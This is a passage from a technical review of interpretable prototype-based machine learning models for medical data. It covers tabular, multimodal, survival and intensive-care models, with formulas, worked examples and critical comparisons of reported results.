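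The frozen model was also less accurate on this dataset. A plausible reason, which Song and colleagues suggest, is that training on labels favors patterns that separate the classes, and these need not look typical to a doctor. The older methods for choosing examples had the same conflict between typical and discriminative cases. The students saw only cases that both models had classified correctly, so the study measured which prototypes they preferred, not whether the prototypes would help them catch a mistake.

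### Building a part from the columns of a table

The order of columns in a patient table is arbitrary, so a window of neighboring columns is meaningless. The LVQ models for hormone disorders avoided this problem by comparing whole profiles. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) introduces MEDIC, a model that learns which columns belong together, aiming for smaller parts that read like a doctor's description.

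It first divides each laboratory value into three ranges. Each range $k$ has a learned center $\mu_k$, and during training a value $x$ belongs to it with the share

$$b_k(x)=\frac{e^{-(x-\mu_k)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-(x-\mu_j)^2/2\sigma^2}} ,$$

where σ controls how much the ranges overlap. Suppose the centers are 1, 3 and 7 and σ is 1. A value of 2.2 then belongs 40% to the low range and 60% to the middle one. These gradual shares tell the training algorithm which way to move the centers. Afterward, the model assigns each value entirely to the range with the nearest center, so 2.2 counts as middle, and the limits are halfway between the centers, at 2 and 5.

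Next, learned masks select groups of these facts, and a penalty keeps the groups small. A small network encodes each group as a short list of numbers. For every prototype, MEDIC finds the closest group in the patient's record, and a linear layer turns the distances into class probabilities. Projection replaces each prototype with a group from a real patient. One prototype for liver cirrhosis combines bilirubin between 0.79 and 3.43, no enlarged liver, and no spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin.

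Some of the learned ranges are close to clinical ones. The lower limit for albumin is 3.70, compared with 3.5 in a standard reference. For copper, however, the lowest range ends at −8.98. Copper levels can't be negative, so the model effectively uses only two ranges for copper.

This is much easier to read than an image patch because the prototype's features are named. Anyone can also check whether a patient fits the prototype. In an example from Karolczak and Stefanowski, MEDIC predicted death for a patient with cirrhosis. The table compares the patient with the closest prototype, which had a similarity of 0.864. ALP and SGOT are enzymes.

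| Condition in the prototype | Patient's value | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2,152 days since registration | 1,217 | Yes |
| Drug code 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Liver not enlarged | Enlarged | No |
| Bilirubin from 0.79 to 3.43 | 0.8 | Yes |
| ALP below 3,668 | 728 | Yes |
| SGOT from 80 to 144 | 71 | No |
| Triglycerides of 172 or more | 125 | No |

The patient fails three of the seven conditions, and three of the four conditions in the second-closest prototype, which has a similarity of 0.846. None of the 14 prototypes fully matches the patient. Twelve require a liver of normal size, one requires bilirubin below 0.79, and one requires albumin of at least 3.82, while the patient's albumin is 2.27. Karolczak and Stefanowski nevertheless list the absence of an enlarged liver among the signals that contributed to the prediction.

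MEDIC compares encodings instead of applying the conditions as rules, although they look like rules. Two groups of facts can have similar encodings even if they disagree on most of the facts. The design doesn't require the patient's closest group to contain the same columns as the prototype. Printing the patient's values next to the conditions is enough to show such mismatches. Hoffmann and colleagues needed an experiment to expose the same gap between similar encodings and visible likeness in bird photographs.

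Karolczak and Stefanowski compared MEDIC with four standard models on three small public datasets. They scored each model by the geometric mean of its sensitivity (the share of sick people it identified as sick) and specificity (the share of healthy people it identified as healthy). A model with 90% sensitivity and 40% specificity would score √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%.

| Model | Cirrhosis (312 patients) | Kidney disease (158) | Diabetes (768) |
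|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 65.6% | 98.9% | 73.3% |
| Random forest | 67.4% | 100% | 74.3% |
| XGBoost | 68.4% | 98.9% | 74.5% |
| Ordinary neural network | 67.7% | 100% | 73.8% |
| MEDIC | 68.9% | 100% | 73.7% |

MEDIC leads by half a point on cirrhosis, which means little with 312 patients and no reported variation between runs. The kidney data are too easy to reveal differences between the models, and MEDIC ranks fourth of five on diabetes. On small tables, it seems about as accurate as the alternatives, including a decision tree that a doctor can already read.

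The cirrhosis scores are probably too high for all five models. One column is the number of days since registration, and in the public dataset this count stops when the patient dies, receives a transplant or reaches the end of the study. Nobody could know this number when making a real prediction, and a low one often means that the patient died early. Five of MEDIC's 14 prototypes use this column, including the closest match for the patient in the example.

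## How can prototypes from several kinds of data be combined?

Suppose the breathless patient's doctor wants a model that uses the chest X-ray, age and blood results together. The stage at which the model combines these modalities largely determines what it can show the doctor.

A model can give each modality its own prototypes and add up the points from each. A doctor can then see the X-ray beside a typical X-ray and the age beside a typical age, with the points for each. The other option is to merge the modalities into one list of numbers and compare that list with prototypes in a joint latent space. A joint prototype can represent a combination, such as a certain shadow in a patient of a certain age, but it may be impossible to display. Elhadri and colleagues give the example of MMPNet, which predicts the sentiment of video clips. Its prototypes mix patterns from several modalities over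 time and can't be converted back into a form that people could interpret.

### One modality can drown out another

Joint distances depend heavily on how the model scales its inputs. Suppose an encoder describes the X-ray with two numbers between 0 and 1, and the model appends the patient's age as a third. The new patient is 70, and the X-ray is encoded as (0.2, 0.9).

| Prototype | X-ray | Age | Squared distance, age in years | Squared distance, age in decades |
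|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, patient A | (0.2, 0.8) | 80 | 100.01 | 1.01 |
| Pneumonia, patient C | (0.9, 0.1) | 72 | 5.13 | 1.17 |

Measuring age in decades instead of years changes the nearest prototype from patient C, whose X-ray is nothing like the new one, to patient A.

Rescaling every input to the same spread stops units from affecting the distance, but a modality described by many numbers can then dominate it. If the encoder describes the X-ray with 256 numbers, and each of them typically differs by 1 between patients, as age does, the X-ray adds about 256 to the squared distance and age adds about 1. Weighting each modality can correct this, but then the explanation depends on the weights, and the best weights may differ between patients.

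### What a sum can't express

Separate prototypes avoid the joint distance but handle context poorly. For example, some loss of brain tissue (atrophy) is normal at 85 but not at 60. In this invented example, a score above zero means disease is more likely than not.

| Patient | Correct score | Correct risk | Score from a sum | Risk from a sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, no atrophy | −2 | 12% | −2 | 12% |
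| 60, atrophy | 2 | 88% | 2 | 88% |
| 85, no atrophy | −1 | 27% | −5 | 0.7% |
| 85, atrophy | −1 | 27% | −1 | 27% |

In a sum, atrophy must add the same number of points at every age. Here it adds 4, which is right for the 60-year-olds, and being 85 subtracts 3. All four patients' scores are still on the correct side of zero, so accuracy wouldn't reveal a problem. But the predicted risk for the 85-year-old without atrophy is far too low, and the explanation for the other 85-year-old counts atrophy as 4 points of evidence for disease, even though atrophy isn't evidence of disease at that age.

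Joint prototypes avoid this problem. For example, one prototype can represent a 60-year-old with atrophy and count toward a prediction of disease, while another can represent an 85-year-old with atrophy and count toward a prediction of health.

### Adding a brain scan to a table

PANIC, which Wolf, Pölsterl and Wachinger (2023), in *Don't PANIC*, introduced, is a pure sum. It sorts people into three classes: healthy, mildly impaired, and demented from Alzheimer's disease. Its inputs are an FDG-PET scan, which shows how much sugar each part of the brain uses, and a table with 41 columns. These include age, sex, education, three protein measurements from spinal fluid, the size of four brain structures, and 31 genetic variants. The score for class $c$ is

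$$\mu^c=\beta_0^c+\sum_{n=1}^{41} f_n^c(x_n)+\sum_{k=1}^{2} g_k^c(\mathcal{I}),$$

where $\beta_0^c$ is a starting value, $x_n$ is the value in column $n$, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the scan. For each continuous column, a small neural network learns a curve $f_n^c$ that turns the value into points. For sex and the genetic variants, the points are a learned multiple of the value. (If a value is missing, the model uses a learned constant.) Each class has two image prototypes, and $g_k^c$ is the cosine similarity between the scan and prototype $k$.

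An image prototype in PANIC can cover several separate regions. Wolf and colleagues wanted this because the hippocampus, which shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease, has a left and a right half, and ProtoPNet would need a prototype for each. Projection then links every prototype to a training scan from the same class.

In a test on 1,245 people, PANIC reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the three classes) of 60.7%, against 56.2% for DAFT, a black-box model that also combines scans with tables. Guessing would give 33%. The standard deviation across five test sets was about 4.5 points for both models, so PANIC may not be better, but there is no sign that its simple structure made it worse. The comparison doesn't show how much combining the modalities helped, because it doesn't include a version of PANIC with only the scan or only the table.

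Anyone can plot the curves and look for mistakes. The curve for the right hippocampus had apparently overfitted to a few people in whom it was very small. One genetic variant lowered the score for Alzheimer's disease, which contradicts earlier research. Wolf and colleagues also consider a 71-year-old patient whose age is wrongly recorded as 30. Age's contribution to the Alzheimer's score would jump from −0.138 to 3.28 and dominate the prediction. The youngest person in the data was 55, so the curve is meaningless at 30, and a doctor who saw the list of contributions would quickly notice the error.

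The same example shows that sums also have a problem of scale. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the whole scan can add at most 2 points to a class, while one bad value in the table can add more than 3.

Scale also complicates the ranking of inputs by importance. Wolf and colleagues average the absolute number of points that each input adds, and the scan ranks first. But a scan with a similarity of 0.8 to all six prototypes would add 1.6 points to every class, which this measure counts as importance even though it has no effect on the probabilities. A better measure would be how much the points differ between classes.

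PANIC can't express that atrophy means less at age 85 than in a younger patient. Some similar models for tabular data add a term for every pair of inputs to capture such interactions, but Wolf and colleagues point out that the number of terms grows with the square of the number of inputs. PANIC would need 861 of these terms, counting the scan as a single input.

### Learning typical ages

The relationship between age and atrophy was the motivation for PIMPNet. De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024), in *Patch-based Intuitive Multimodal Prototypes Network (PIMPNet) for Alzheimer's Disease classification*, extended PIP-Net with five prototypes that are simply ages. The similarity between a patient's age $x$ and a prototypical age $t$ is

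$$p=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\left(\frac{x-t}{4}\right)^{16}}} .$$

At a distance of two years, the fraction in parentheses is 0.5, its sixteenth power is almost zero, and the similarity is about 1.0. The similarity falls to 1/√2, or 0.71, at four years and to 0.04 at six, so each prototype works like an age bracket about eight years wide with soft edges. De Santi and colleagues first tried the formula from ProtoTree, but it gave a similarity of only 0.13 at two years, which is too low because a two-year gap hardly matters in Alzheimer's disease.

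The model combines the age scores and the presence scores of the image prototypes in one list, then adds up the points as PIP-Net does. Only the closest age prototype contributes to a prediction. The data came from 307 healthy people and 243 people with Alzheimer's disease, each with a structural MRI scan.

| Encoder | Input | Accuracy | Healthy people correct | Alzheimer's patients correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
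| ResNet-18 | Scan | 83% | 86% | 79% |
| ResNet-18 | Scan and age | 84% | 89% | 77% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Scan | 65% | 56% | 76% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Scan and age | 72% | 86% | 55% |

With the better encoder, adding age prototypes made no real difference. With the weaker one, accuracy rose by seven points, but the scan-only model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points. The model with age also missed many more Alzheimer's patients than the scan-only model. De Santi and colleagues conclude that age prototypes did not improve performance.

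One likely reason is that the healthy people were 76 years old on average and the patients 75, so age by itself says little about who is ill. Age could help only by changing how the scan is interpreted, which adding the scores together can't do. De Santi and colleagues also suspect that joining the scores may not capture the relationship between age and image prototypes, and they plan to try a different classifier that people can still interpret. Another possible cause they mention is that only the image prototypes were pretrained.

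The learned ages may be another reason. They started evenly spaced between 40 and 90, but with ResNet-18, three of the five ended up within two years of each other in every training run. In the first run, the five ages were 65.8, 65.8, 66.1, 76.8 and 81.0. Duplicate prototypes are a known problem in ProtoPNet, but here they also leave parts of the age range uncovered. A 58-year-old and a 90-year-old both have a similarity below 0.01 to all five ages, so age has almost no effect on their predictions, even though these are the people for whom knowing the normal amount of atrophy would matter most.

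Giving each modality its own prototypes also doesn't guarantee that a doctor can interpret them. The ResNet-18 version found an average of 74 prototypes in each scan, and 59% of the volume inside its image prototypes was background.

### Skipping an expensive test

A sum can still be useful when one modality is much more informative but costly. Bahng, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *What You See is (Usually) What You Get*, identified 516 species of insects from photographs and DNA. Photographs are cheap, while collecting DNA costs money and often means capturing or killing the animal. They trained one ProtoPNet on each modality and averaged the class scores. For species $j$, with image score $I_j$ and genetic score $G_j$, the combined score is

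$$\hat{y}_j = w_j I_j+(1-w_j)\,G_j ,$$

where $w_j$ is a learned weight between 0 and 1.

To determine whether it needs the DNA, the model first predicts the genetic scores from the photograph. A method called conformal prediction then uses held-out examples to put a margin of error $\delta_j$ around each predicted score. Finally, the model tests the worst case, in which the leading species' genetic score is as low as the margin allows and every other genetic score is as high as it allows. If the leading species still ranks first, the model answers from the photograph without using the DNA.

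Suppose the weight on the photograph is 0.4 and every margin is 3. The leading species has an image score of 10 and a predicted genetic score of 8, so its worst case is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. A rival with an image score of 4 and a predicted genetic score of 5 can reach at most 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.4, so the DNA is unnecessary. If the rival's image score were 6, it could reach 7.2, which is more than 7, and the DNA would be needed.

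| Model | Balanced accuracy | Insects classified without DNA |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, photographs only | 79.06% | 100% |
| ProtoPNet, DNA only | 98.16% | 0% |
| Combined, always uses both | 97.57% | 0% |
| Combined, 95% confidence | 97.32% | 40.26% |
| Tree, DNA only | 87.50% | 0% |
| Combined tree | 82.60% | 76.15% |

Using both photographs and DNA for every insect was 0.6 points less accurate than using DNA alone. But with photographs, the model can skip the DNA test for 40% of the insects and lose less than a point of accuracy compared with the DNA-only ProtoPNet. Without two extra loss terms, which reward a larger lead in the worst case and a larger weight on the photograph, it could skip only 10% of the tests.

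The 95% refers to whether DNA would change the model's answer, so the answer could still be wrong. Bahng and colleagues calculate the margin for each species separately and acknowledge that a strict guarantee would need a correction for checking so many species at once. At nearly every confidence level they tested, the model wrongly skipped the DNA much less often than the limit allowed.

They suggest that doctors could use the same approach to avoid expensive or invasive tests. Measuring the spinal fluid proteins in PANIC's table would be a natural test to avoid, because it requires a needle in the lower back. But few medical tests identify a disease as reliably as DNA identifies an insect's species, so a hospital might avoid fewer tests or lose more accuracy.

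The combined tree in the table extends ProtoTree. Each branch point checks either an image prototype or a genetic one, and the model needs the DNA only if an insect's path reaches a genetic prototype. Unlike a sum, a tree can make the meaning of one modality depend on another. A tree for dementia could split on age first and then require more atrophy for a diagnosis on the branch for older people, and a doctor could follow both steps. The insect tree was much less accurate than the weighted average, but trees also did worse with DNA alone, so combining the modalities isn't the only cause of the gap.

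Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl's joint prototypes are another readable way to express combinations. Each one is a typical list of similarity scores. A joint prototype with high scores for both "atrophy" and "about 60 years old" would make the interaction between them explicit. But the method has been tested only on movement and artificial data, so it's unclear how well it would work for scans and tables.

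### Joint prototypes that nobody can see

MMPNet, the sentiment model that Elhadri and colleagues criticize, uses separate and joint prototypes at once. Song, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal prototypical network for interpretable sentiment classification*, trained it to tell whether a person in a video is speaking positively or negatively, from the words, the face and the voice. Each modality has 40 local prototypes, which match short stretches of time. The model also summarizes each modality in one list of numbers, joins the three lists, and compares the result with global prototypes. The class probabilities are

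$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}=\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{m}(\mathbf{s}_m+\mathbf{s}^g_m)\,\mathbf{W}\Big),$$

where $m$ runs over the three modalities, $\mathbf{s}_m$ holds the 40 local similarity scores, and $\mathbf{s}^g_m$ holds 40 global ones. The weights in $\mathbf{W}$ are 1 for a prototype's own class and −½ for the other.

The model adds up the scores that share a prototype number before it weights them. Suppose prototype 7 belongs to the positive class and scores 3 for the words, 1 for the face and 0.5 for the voice, while the corresponding global scores total 4. These scores add 8.5 points to the positive class. The user can look up the moments in the video that produced the 4.5 points for words, face and voice, but not what the other 4 points represent.

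On a test set of 686 clips, MMPNet was 75.1% accurate, compared with 70.7% for an ordinary network that used only the words and 72.2% for the best black-box model that used words, face and voice. A version of MMPNet with only its word prototypes reached 72.1%, so the rest of the model added three points, or about 20 clips. On a larger dataset, MMPNet scored 73.4%, against 70.5% for words alone. All these models used GloVe, an old method that gives each word the same encoding in every sentence. A modern language model would probably make more accurate predictions from the words alone, so adding the face and voice would help less.

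Joint prototypes are hard to display for two reasons. First, a global prototype in MMPNet is a learned list of numbers with no example attached. Projection could fix this, but Song and colleagues train the model with only the classification loss and don't describe a projection step. Second, even if users had a real clip to watch, they wouldn't know whether a new video matched the clip's words, face or voice.

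### Real patients in a joint space

*ProtoMedX* (Lopez Pellicer, Mariucci and colleagues, 2025) solves the first of these problems by projecting its prototypes onto real patients. It classifies bone health as normal, osteopenia (low bone density) or osteoporosis. Its dataset has lower-spine scans of 4,160 patients from Britain's National Health Service and 11 items from each patient's record, such as age, weight, smoking and previous fractures. Each class has six prototypes. The doctor sees the three nearest ones as past patients, with their records and how much each one counted toward the prediction.

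To balance the modalities, the model computes a weight α between 0 and 1 for every patient and combines two similarity scores:

$$\text{similarity}=\alpha\,S_{\text{scan}}+(1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{record}} .$$

If a patient has a similarity of 0.9 to a prototype's scan and 0.3 to its record, the combined similarity is 0.78 when the scan's weight, α, is 0.8, and 0.54 when α is 0.4. This is a sensible way to handle the problem of scale, because the model can give more weight to the scan for one patient and to the record for another. Replacing α with equal weights lowered accuracy by about one point.

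Before any matching, a cross-attention step mixes the encodings of the scan and the record, and the published procedure measures distances to the prototypes from this mixture. The apparent similarity between scans may therefore already include the patient's age, so α = 0.8 can't be read as "80% of this match comes from the scan". The encoded patches in vision transformers have the same mixing problem.

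ProtoMedX reached 87.58% accuracy with scans alone and 89.8% with scans and records together. The test set was a fifth of the data, so the difference amounts to about 18 patients in a single split. An ordinary network trained on the same data scored 87.8% with or without the records. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues themselves call ProtoMedX's improvement marginal and think the model leaves some information unused.

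The records may have had little to add. The three classes are defined by the T-score, which compares a patient's bone density with that of healthy young people. A score above −1 is normal, and a score below −2.5 means osteoporosis. The scanner calculates the T-score from the same measurement that produces the image, so the scan alone determines the correct class, and age or smoking are only indirect clues. Predicting who will later break a bone would be a better test of combining scans and records, because the items in the records are known risk factors for fractures.

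Several of the reported figures are also inconsistent. The class counts of 2,224, 1,398 and 538 are 53%, 34% and 13% of the patients, but the paper elsewhere gives 45%, 38% and 17%. It also gives the accuracy with both modalities as 89.2% in one place. In an example explanation, all three of the nearest prototypes are osteoporosis patients, and the model's confidence is 91.4%. The published formula would give 100% for three votes for the same class, so either the formula or the display must be incomplete. These may be harmless errors, but outsiders can't check because the data are private.

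### Survival models: past patients or summaries of tissue?

Cancer researchers have combined prototypes from different modalities more often than researchers in most other fields, usually to predict how long patients will live. Their models take measurements of the patient's genes and a microscope image of the tumor, which is so large that they cut it into thousands of patches. They usually evaluate the models with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order of survival, which is 0.5 for guessing.

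*ProtoMM* (Yang, Ying and Tong, 2025) uses both joint and separate prototypes, in two layers. One layer treats a patient's data as a single case, and the other keeps the modalities apart. The model predicts survival in brain cancer with a C-index of 0.793, comparable to the best black-box models. A doctor could use the first layer to find a similar patient and the second to see how the two patients are alike, provided that both layers affect the prediction. Switching off one layer at a time would test whether they do.

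In many other survival models, "prototype" means something other than a past patient. The model in *Multimodal Prototyping for cancer survival prediction* (2024) condenses each tumor image into 16 to 32 tissue patterns and the gene measurements into 50 groups of genes with related functions. These patterns and groups are its prototypes. Their main purpose is to shorten the input so that combining the image and gene data takes less computation.

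ProtoPathway, a more recent design, works in a similar way but learns its tissue patterns while it learns to predict survival. In Gallagher-Syed, Pitzalis and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoPathway*, the summary for pattern $k$ is

$$t_k=\frac{\sum_n \alpha_{nk}\,h_n}{\sum_n \alpha_{nk}},$$

where $h_n$ is the encoding of patch $n$ and $\alpha_{nk}$ is the degree to which the patch fits the pattern. If one patch fits with 0.9 and another with 0.1, the summary is 90% the first patch and 10% the second. What the model passes on is thus a description of the patient's own tissue, and the explanation never compares the patient with anyone else.

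Such summaries can still be informative. ProtoPathway can color the tumor image by pattern, so a pathologist can check whether areas of one color contain the same kind of tissue. It also produces a table that links each pattern to 662 groups of genes, but the table describes only one of the three streams of information used for the prediction, so it can't fully explain the result. *Interpretable Multimodal Cancer Prototyping with Whole Slide Images and Incompletely Paired Genomics* (2025) derives its tissue patterns from written descriptions that draw on pathologists' knowledge, so the patterns have a meaning from the start. According to Gallagher-Syed and colleagues, another model, PIBD, uses prototypes only as filters that select informative parts of the input.

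FeatProto, introduced in *Multimodal Feature Prototype Learning for Interpretable and Discriminative Cancer Survival Prediction* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to comparing a patient with past patients. It divides survival times into four intervals and stores prototypes for each. "Typical" prototypes start as the patients closest to the average of their interval, and "wandering" prototypes are patients further from it. The two types are much like the prototypes and criticisms of MMD-critic. Each prototype jointly encodes the tumor image and the genes.

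During training, a new patient $x$ updates the most similar typical prototype by the rule

$$p_{\text{new}}=\lambda\,p_{\text{old}}+(1-\lambda)\,x .$$

Each prototype is therefore a blend of patients, which Bien and Tibshirani would have objected to. But the best value of λ was 0.1, so after two updates a prototype is 90% the latest patient, 9% the one before and 1% everything older. FeatProto also records which patients contributed and by how much. Showing the doctor the latest patient is thus a reasonable approximation, although the doctor still can't tell whether the match came from the tissue or the genes.

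Jiang and colleagues replaced the last layer of three existing black-box models with FeatProto. Averaged over four types of cancer, the models' C-indexes rose from 0.717 to 0.732, from 0.724 to 0.745, and from 0.734 to 0.746. The prototypes didn't reduce accuracy, but the improvement depends on fine-tuning. FeatProto scores each interval by combining the patient's similarity to the nearest prototype, to all prototypes on average, and to the center of the interval. For lung cancer, the best mix of these three raised one model's C-index from 0.676 to 0.717, while weighting them equally left it almost unchanged at 0.675.

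The larger version of FeatProto has 40 typical and 5 wandering prototypes, apparently for each of the four intervals, for a total of 180. The bladder cancer dataset has 373 patients, about 300 of them available for training in each run. That is more than one prototype for every two training patients, which is too many to be a small set of typical cases that a doctor could review in advance.

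## Why have so few been tested on mixed clinical records?

Most prototype models could use only the chest X-ray from the breathless patient's record. Of the 53 papers on part-prototype models that Elhadri and colleagues analyzed, 42 deal with images, four with sequences, two with text, and one each with graphs, sound and video. Another combines images with language, and the last, presumably the MMPNet paper on sentiment in videos, is labeled "multimodal". Possibly none of the 53 deals with mixed clinical records.

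However, the search behind these counts misses a lot of medical work. In January 2026, Elhadri and colleagues collected the 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and kept only relevant ones from 17 leading venues, none of which specializes in medicine. They also excluded workshop papers, which ruled out ProtoMedX, the bone health model.

Le and colleagues searched the medical literature up to November 2026, but only for studies that include images, so a model that uses only vital signs and notes would not appear in their survey. At least 19 of their 101 core studies combine modalities, most of them in two areas.

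| Task | Core studies | Multimodal | Typical combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 22 | 2 | Images and text |
| Survival and prognosis | 11 | 8 | Tumor images and genes |
| Report generation | 7 | 7 | Images and text |

None of these 40 studies lists vital signs or laboratory values among its inputs. Three of the survival models combine three or more modalities. ProtoMM combines the most, with tumor slides, brain scans, gene measurements and demographics. It is also the only one of the 11 that explains its predictions with whole past cases.

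These figures are also undercounts. For classification, the core excludes workshop papers and models tested only on private data, so ProtoMedX would be excluded for both reasons. But two surveys with such different methods are unlikely to have both missed a large body of work on scans, notes and vital signs.

### Matching patients with typical courses

The closest attempts use hospital records from intensive care. *Think as a Doctor* (2025) introduces ProtoDoctor, which predicts whether a patient will die before leaving the hospital. After exclusions, Li, Zhao and colleagues used 21,139 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care admissions to a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Of the admissions they used, 13% ended in death.

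ProtoDoctor uses measurements from the first 48 hours, such as blood pressure, breathing rate and coma scores, and a few demographic details, such as age, sex and weight. It has 50 prototypes for typical clinical courses and 20 for typical demographic groups. For each course $k$, the model computes a strength $s_k$ between 0 and 1. It also assigns the patient to the single closest demographic group, $m$. The score for death is

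$$z = v_m+\sum_{k=1}^{50}(w_k+\Delta_{k,m})\,s_k ,$$

where $v_m$ is the risk of the group itself, $w_k$ is the usual weight of the course, and $\Delta_{k,m}$ adjusts that weight for the group.

Suppose a course with falling blood pressure has a weight of 2 and a strength of 0.9. If the adjustment to the weight is +1 for one group and −0.5 for another, the course adds 2.7 points for a patient in the first group and 1.35 for a patient in the second. ProtoDoctor can express this interaction, which PANIC's plain sum can't, because it learns a separate adjustment for each of the 1,000 pairs of course and group. Even with these adjustments, a doctor could check the result with a calculator.

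Projection ties both kinds of prototype to real admissions. For one patient who died, the display shows the details of a typical member of the patient's group, the 48-hour curves of the most similar course, and the predicted risk before and after the adjustment. The curves show falling blood pressure, failing breathing and a deep coma. The two prototypes can come from different people, so the doctor may see one past patient's age and weight next to another's vital signs.

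The display leaves out most of the calculation because it shows only the closest of the 50 courses, although training encourages about five to be strongly present in each patient. In this example, the adjustment also raised the predicted risk of death from 80.0% to 99.5%, which multiplies the odds by about 50. Such a large effect is hard to believe when the main risk factor in this group was obesity.

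The lower figure is partly arbitrary too. Adding 1 to a course's usual weight and subtracting 1 from all 20 of its adjustments would change the risk "before adjustment" but leave every prediction the same. A penalty on the size of the adjustments determines which version the model learns, so a doctor should not read 80.0% as the risk for an average patient with these vital signs.

Li and colleagues evaluated how well the model ranks patients by risk, but not whether the risk percentages it predicts are realistic. Besides AUROC, they used AUPRC, which emphasizes finding the patients who die. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 13% here. In the table below, ConCare is a neural network that weights its inputs by importance. The researchers adapted ProtoryNet and PahNet, an ECG model, to this task.

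| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoDoctor | 86.7% | 54.2% |
| ProtoDoctor without adjustments | 86.1% | 53.1% |
| ConCare | 86.7% | 51.0% |
| ProtoryNet, adapted | 85.8% | 52.1% |
| PahNet, adapted | 84.9% | 46.8% |

The prototypes didn't make ProtoDoctor less accurate than ConCare. The adjustments added 1.1 points of AUPRC, but this is weak evidence that they help, because the standard deviation between training runs is about as large.

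The team also interviewed 40 intensive care experts, who each rated explanations from either ProtoDoctor or the adapted ProtoryNet for two patients. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated ProtoDoctor's reasoning 2.75 for being reasonable and 2.65 for being trustworthy, compared with 1.55 and 1.30 for ProtoryNet's. The panel was large for such a study, but the experts saw only correct predictions, as did the medical students who compared ECG prototypes.

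### Adding the notes

*CTPD* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines vital signs from MIMIC-III with the notes written during the same stay. Its model uses the first 48 hours of data to predict death and the first 24 hours to predict which of 25 conditions a patient has. The table compares the model's AUROC with the best result for each modality alone.

| Input | Death | 25 conditions |
|---|---|---|
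| Vital signs | 86.1% | 75.4% |
| Notes | 85.7% | 82.1% |
| Both (CTPD) | 88.2% | 83.3% |

Combining the two modalities clearly helps, and the benefit may be larger than these figures show. CTPD encodes the notes with BERT-Tiny, a language model with only 4.4 million parameters, and a current model would probably extract more information from them.

Removing CTPD's prototypes lowered its AUROC to 86.9% for deaths and 82.2% for the conditions. Each of the 16 prototypes is a list of numbers rather than a past patient. The lists start out random and change during training. For each new patient, the model turns them into summaries of that patient's own vital signs and notes, much as ProtoPathway summarizes a patient's own tissue. The model has no projection step, and its predictions also use hourly encodings that bypass the prototypes.

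A clinician would therefore see no similar case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the focus on encodings limits how well people can interpret the model, and they plan to explore retrieving examples. One of the two intensive care models uses notes and the other shows past patients, but neither does both.

### Is there too little data?

The usual explanation for the gap is that few public datasets contain several modalities for the same patients. The survey by Le and colleagues supports this, as researchers evidently build multimodal prototype models where paired data already exist. Seven of the eight multimodal survival models in the table above use The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that pairs tumor images with gene measurements. Five of the seven models that write reports use MIMIC-CXR, which pairs chest X-rays with radiologists' reports.

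A shortage of data can't explain why so few prototype models combine vital signs with notes. Wang and colleagues found notes for 20,259 of the 21,139 stays (96%) in the mortality task. Researchers outside prototype learning have also combined different types of clinical data for years. For example, MedFuse, one of the models Wang and colleagues compared with CTPD, was designed in 2022 for vital signs and chest X-rays.

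Data scarcity better explains why few models have been tested on unusual combinations, such as the private bone scans and patient records used for ProtoMedX. Scarcity also makes results harder to check. ProtoDoctor's reported results all come from one Boston hospital, and testing it at a second would show whether the patient courses it treats as typical are also typical elsewhere.

### Gaps in the record

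Hospital data are irregular. A monitor may record the heart rate every minute, while the laboratory measures glucose twice a day. Researchers commonly repeat the last measured value until the next one arrives, or insert a normal value if there is no earlier measurement.

The comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that filling gaps this way reduces accuracy only slightly. An ordinary convolutional network trained on the filled-in vital signs had an AUROC of 85.8% for predicting deaths and 75.4% for predicting the 25 conditions. The best results from methods designed for irregular measurements were 86.1% and 74.0%.

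Filled-in values do more harm to explanations. If nobody has measured the breathless patient's glucose, a flat line filled in at a normal value could match a past patient whose glucose really was normal, and the doctor would see agreement without evidence. ProtoDoctor fills in missing values before encoding, both for new patients and for the past admissions it displays. Drawing the filled-in hours in a different style would be an easy improvement, but the published description of the display doesn't mention it.

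A whole modality can also be missing, for example if a patient arrives unconscious and nobody has written a note yet. CTPD needs both modalities, and Wang and colleagues left this problem for later work. Le and colleagues address it in cancer with ProSurv, which stores typical tumor images and gene profiles for groups of patients with different survival times. If a patient has no gene test, the model uses the tumor image to look up matching gene profiles and reconstructs the missing data from them.

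Filling in a patient's missing genetic data from typical patients could improve predictions, but it would make a prototype explanation circular. The patient's genes would look typical because the model had copied them. The LVQ models for hormone disorders avoided this by leaving missing values out of the distance, and a multimodal model could do the same when a clinical note is missing. Missing data therefore make accurate explanations harder to design, but don't rule out prototype models.

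### What should the model compare?

A prototype for classifying bird photos can be a part of the bird, such as its head, but a stay in intensive care has no obvious equivalent. Elhadri and colleagues list how to define prototypes for text and sensor data as an open problem, and the intensive care models each approach it differently. ProtoDoctor compares 48 hours as a whole, the adapted ProtoryNet compares one hour at a time, and CTPD looks for patterns at three time scales.

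The choice of unit seems to matter to doctors. Experts who saw ProtoryNet's explanations objected that a sequence of typical hourly states wasn't enough to judge a patient's risk. This may account for part of ProtoDoctor's lead in the ratings, although its display also included the demographic adjustment. Li and colleagues aren't fully satisfied with their own unit either, noting that doctors often follow a few related measurements together, such as the oxygen supplied, the oxygen in the blood and the breathing rate.

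The motivating example for CTPD suggests that prototypes could work across modalities if each one represented a clinical event. In one hospital stay, the notes record that a patient's need for extra oxygen fell from 8 liters to 4 and then to 2, and the vital signs show the same recovery. Doctors already have words for an event like "breathing is recovering," and each modality provides its own evidence of it. A prototype for such an event could show a passage from a note beside the matching stretch of the vital-sign curves.

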